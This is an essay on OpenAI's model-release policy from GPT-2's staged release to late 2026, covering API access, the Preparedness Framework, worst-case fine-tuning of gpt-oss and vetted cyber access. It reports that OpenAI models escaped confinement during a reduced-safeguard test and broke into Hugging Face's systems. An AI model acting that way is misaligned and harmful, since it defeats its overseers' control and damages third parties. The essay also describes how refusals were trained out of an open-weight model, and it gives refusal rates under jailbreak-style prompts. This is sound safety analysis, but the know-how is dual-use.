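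Google made this easier. Shevlane found that all the main replication projects had trained their models on Google's cloud computing service, and that Google had given some of them free computing power, apparently to advertise its own chips. A norm against releasing such models had little chance while a supplier of computing power gained from every new one. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of computing, mostly on versions they didn't need, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. By 2024 the cost was around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024).

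It did persuade some people. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his copy unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and described Russian disinformation campaigns, which didn't quite convince him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of future AI, told him that GPT-2 itself was probably not very harmful, but that it was important for laboratories with far more dangerous systems to feel free to take their time. Leahy decided not to release his copy. It turned out to be much weaker than the original, so attackers lost very little from this success for the norm.

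Companies were easier to persuade than students. The start-up Hugging Face held back its larger model until OpenAI released its own, and so did the Israeli company AI21, even though it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Shevlane thinks this is because companies can order their researchers not to publish and employ lawyers who worry about bad press. Universities rarely have such control. He estimates that the staged release delayed the public availability of a comparable model by four to seven months and calls it a partial success. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with little or moderate skill, the same group that Brundage and colleagues had thought restrictions could reach.

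Other critics accused OpenAI of hype. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points. The critic had a point, since the methods were not new, but a small gain in predicting single words can go with a large gain in writing coherent pages, which was what worried OpenAI. Researchers also resented that journalists had tried the model before they could. Shevlane points out that academics are sensitive about credit, and that any laboratory that calls its result uniquely dangerous is also claiming credit for a breakthrough.

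OpenAI's staff didn't deny that they wanted attention. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on the day of the release, Clark compared OpenAI to a company that tells the press its new lawnmower leaks a little oil. He hoped journalists, who thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, would start a better discussion. His colleague Amanda Askell said OpenAI was at least being honest about what it was holding back and why.

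The most serious objection came from Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington. He and his colleagues had built Grover, a family of models that wrote fake news, and found that these models could also be trained to recognise fake news with 92% accuracy. Zellers concluded that withholding large models was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no defence ready when attackers built their own. OpenAI had offered his group only restricted access to GPT-2 and had given none to the Brown students, who had wanted to study it. Both groups then built their own models, so by restricting researchers' access OpenAI helped to cause the replications it was trying to delay.

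Solaiman and colleagues replied that a released model helps attackers as well as defenders, and that no detector is impenetrable. They also found evidence against part of Zellers's argument, since their best detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, and outperformed detectors built from GPT-2 itself. Its accuracy was about 95% on text from the largest version. A researcher could train such a detector on samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each setting of each model in May. This kind of research therefore needed the text more than the weights, although other research, such as fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, did need the weights. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, its stated reasons included helping with detection and completing a full test of staged release.

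Defenders of the decision doubted that publishing research on an attack reliably produces a defence. One researcher told Shevlane that wide access to early nuclear technology would not have given anyone a good defence against nuclear bombs. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers had taken their belief in openness from computer security, and that openness probably does less for security in AI. This seems right for fake news, because a software company can fix a flaw once somebody reveals it, but a detector only helps if websites pay to run it and readers care about the result.

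### The link to the 2018 report

Seven people signed the February announcement, and three of them, Clark, Dario Amodei and Brundage, had co-written the 2018 report. Two other co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement. Crootof and another co-author, Haydn Belfield, commented on *Release Strategies*.

Yet OpenAI didn't cite the report as its reason. The text of the announcement quotes the Charter and never names the report. The 82 references in Solaiman and colleagues' paper don't include it either, although Brundage and Clark are the paper's second and third authors. The Charter probably owed little to Brundage as an employee, since Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) still placed him at the Future of Humanity Institute on 25 April, after the Charter was published. Clark and Amodei were already at OpenAI by then, but so were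 the leaders who had been discussing publishing less since 2016.

OpenAI's wording is better evidence of a connection to the report. It called the release "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with experience of the problem, as the report had. The comparison with disclosure in cybersecurity is loose, because there was no equivalent of a software patch to protect people against misuse of GPT-2. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Brundage explained the decision by the ease of copying a trained system and its superhuman speed and scale, which are among the properties the report's forecasts relied on. He added that researchers had held back results before, but that OpenAI had explicitly given misuse as its reason and explained itself openly to encourage debate. The report had asked anyone who published less to explain their decision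 in this way.

Shevlane anonymously quotes one of the report's authors at OpenAI, who said of publication norms that "talk is cheap" and that it is harder "to actually do something about it". This suggests that at least one author saw GPT-2 as a chance to act on a question the report had left open. The quote is the most direct testimony on this point, but it is a single recollection from after the event. It fits the senior colleague's remark that OpenAI withheld the model partly as "a symbolic thing".

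## OpenAI's release policy from the 2020 API to December 2026

GPT-2 was the last of OpenAI's leading language models that anyone could download. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many, and OpenAI did not release its weights.

### Selling access to GPT-3

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, which let outside software send requests to a model kept on OpenAI's servers. This closely resembled the 2018 report's central access licensing. OpenAI's terms let it cut off customers whose products involved harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns, or had weak safeguards. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had suggested limiting how fast a customer could send requests, while OpenAI listed limits on text length, active monitoring and human supervision as ways to make a product safer. Later that year, OpenAI began charging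 by the amount of text, which made bulk abuse more expensive.

OpenAI also reviewed every application before it went live, which the report had not suggested. The company asked who would use the product, how they might misuse it, and how freely they could generate text. It was most worried about tools that produced large amounts of text from any prompt.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models. The first was to help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights. The third was that it could respond to misuse of an API, whereas nobody can change access to a model after releasing it. The expense of running the models was a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have done both. Revenue and control over misuse were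 both reasons to withhold them. A company that cared only about revenue might therefore have made the same choice, so the decision alone doesn't show how much safety counted.

Tens of thousands of researchers applied to the academic access programme, but OpenAI started with very few. One early partner was the University of Washington, where Zellers had complained about restricted access to GPT-2. Microsoft got broader access in September 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to it for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020).

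### GPT-4 and the warning about secrecy

OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and training method, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and the amount of computing used. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models.

Brundage and colleagues had warned against making misuse an excuse for more secrecy than the danger required. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 had would probably not help a fraudster, who without the weights would still need an enormous amount of computing to train a copy. Rival laboratories, however, could use such details. There is a safety argument for withholding the details from them, since a careless rival might build something dangerous sooner, but it concerns racing, which the 2018 report left out, rather than malicious use.

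Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for keeping details of GPT-4 secret, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 therefore comes close to what the report warned about, except that the company admitted its commercial motive. It also published a long account of the model's risks, based partly on red teaming by outside experts. In its Charter, OpenAI had predicted that it would publish less of its research but still share safety work.

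### A formal review before release

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework is the closest OpenAI has come to the report's pre-publication risk assessment, although it applies more to products than to papers.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 would. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that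 "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject it. So OpenAI itself decides whether a model it hopes to sell is safe.

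"Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This threshold is much higher than in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over concerns about fake news and spam. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI mostly has to catch such abuse after release. Spear phishing, the 2018 forecast with the best experimental support, would probably not delay a release under the framework.

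### The burden of proof

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, saying that he wanted, among other things, more freedom to publish. In March 2025 OpenAI posted an account of its approach to safety, in which it attributed the GPT-2 decision to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap, so even weak systems called for great caution. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and favoured learning from successive releases.

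Brundage objected on X that this rewrote history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the same approach it now recommended. Nobody, he said, had based the decision on a sudden leap. He granted that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but said OpenAI could not have known that beforehand. He was more worried that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

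He is right about what OpenAI did in 2019, though it had no schedule of steps when it made the announcement that February. In its account, OpenAI also judges the decision by how harmless GPT-2 turned out to be, which is a poor way to judge a precaution.

Six weeks later OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked Max Tegmark for his view. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, the charity that had helped pay for the 2018 report.

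The clause has some logic, because if criminals can already use a dangerous model with no safeguards, strict rules on a similar one protect few people and mostly burden honest customers. But if every developer adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their rules, and each adjustment would make the next easier to justify. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down if it applied them strictly, but OpenAI judges its own compliance.

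### Giving away gpt-oss

OpenAI had meanwhile come under pressure to be more open. According to VentureBeat, Altman told Reddit users in February 2025 that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" in not releasing more open-source AI. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. OpenAI argued in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models help small organisations and poorer countries, and that American ones help spread "democratic AI". The company still kept its most valuable intellectual property secret, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

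Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so testing whether the released version refuses dangerous requests reveals little about its risks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead retrained a model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

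The researchers first gave the larger model extra training that rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Next they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology. They trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols. Another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors in the protocols for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles, then tested it on professional-level puzzles held back from training and on five simulated computer networks.

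The retrained model scored lower than o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, on which it scored a point higher. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both areas. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. In separate tests, the charity SecureBio found it about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available in downloadable models, and this helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead.

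OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models in the same way, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. It also found that halving some of the biology data in the original training made no clear difference to the model's ability, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to make open models safe by filtering their training data. The tests were also limited to the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when someone finds better methods.

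Comparing a release with what is already public has its own weakness, because small improvements add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model four points better than the last, each can call its own contribution marginal, even though together they have added 40 points. OpenAI's High threshold should guard against this because it compares models with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

But outsiders can't check where that threshold lies. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. One of the six was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology, but did not share them.

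METR's review was limited. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI approve its post. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. The assessment was still much more serious than the one GPT-2 received. In 2019 OpenAI mostly studied what people did with the model after each release, while this time it attempted the worst misuse itself before release.

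### Choosing the users

In August 2025 OpenAI thought its released models were well below the High level in cybersecurity. By February 2026 it was treating one model as High and by September it had one at Critical, and it responded by sorting its customers into groups.

OpenAI began sorting users by identity on 5 February 2026, when it published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from an owner who wants to fix them or a thief who has stolen the code, so a blanket rule would either fail the owner or help the thief. OpenAI therefore offered to reduce obstacles for security professionals who verified their identity, but they still had to follow its usage policies. It also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

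In April OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. A preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

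This combines two of the report's ideas, selective sharing and central access. Unlike the trusted organisations the report imagined, OpenAI's vetted users have no say in who else gets access.

That summer, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The 2018 report had discussed limits on publication mainly as something researchers would adopt themselves.

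GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models escaped their confinement during a test with reduced safeguards and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Vetting customers can't prevent such an incident, because no malicious customer was involved.

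OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. She wrote that its new monitoring required about 20% more computing. Revising safety rules just as a model approaches their highest threshold invites suspicion, although OpenAI did delay the model and increase its monitoring.

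Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying customers and developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI staged the release by customer rather than by model size, and much faster than GPT-2's nine-month release. It gave a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to admit more defenders later.

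In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, so refusals alone are not enough. OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for abuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It can do this only because the model stays on its servers. Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of gpt-oss, whose weights can be downloaded.

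### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods used and the dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on cryptography.

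Of all OpenAI's decisions since GPT-2, this one most resembles what the 2018 report described, because the companies held back a research result and not just a product. It also fits the report's comparison with computer security better than GPT-2 did, because defenders can install the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. But replacing cryptography takes much longer than patching a web server. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to replace it in their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

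The companies defended doing the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the methods can only delay them. That may be enough here, because the extra time has a definite use. But withholding the methods also prevents independent cryptographers from checking the companies' judgement that the public faces no immediate threat.

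### The case against restricted access

OpenAI now has much of the concentrated power that worried some participants at the Oxford workshop. It decides who counts as a defender, which uses are legitimate and when a model is safe enough. It also has to consider its shareholders. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to reassure governments about safety while convincing investors that their businesses are growing fast.

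OpenAI can fairly reply that it has competitors, that it is admitting thousands of users, and that gpt-oss gives everyone a model that nobody can take away. But gpt-oss was deliberately weaker than OpenAI's best models when it came out, so free copies of it do little about the danger Altman conceded in 2015, that a bad actor might be the only one with a far stronger AI. Releasing the weights of a model like Astra would give attackers a tool for breaking into well-protected systems, and there would be no way to recall it. Restricting access concentrates power, which is a serious drawback, but for a model that dangerous, releasing the weights looks worse.

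The loss of outside scrutiny is easier to repair. A researcher who uses an API can test what a model does but can't examine its weights, and the owner can end the research by closing an account. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. These assessors should see far more than METR did in 2025. But only four organisations have this access, and they have it at OpenAI's invitation, whereas even a critic the company dislikes can examine a downloadable model.

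Restricting release may also be futile, as critics argued about GPT-2. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong cybersecurity abilities would soon be widely available, some with public weights. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI responds that defenders have a brief advantage and should use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers catch up.

This only works if defenders get the tools in time. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work, and that it expected this to happen more often at launch than it ultimately wanted. A large company can apply for vetted access and wait for approval, but the few volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of free software may not have the time. Attackers can use a single flaw in that software against everyone who runs it.
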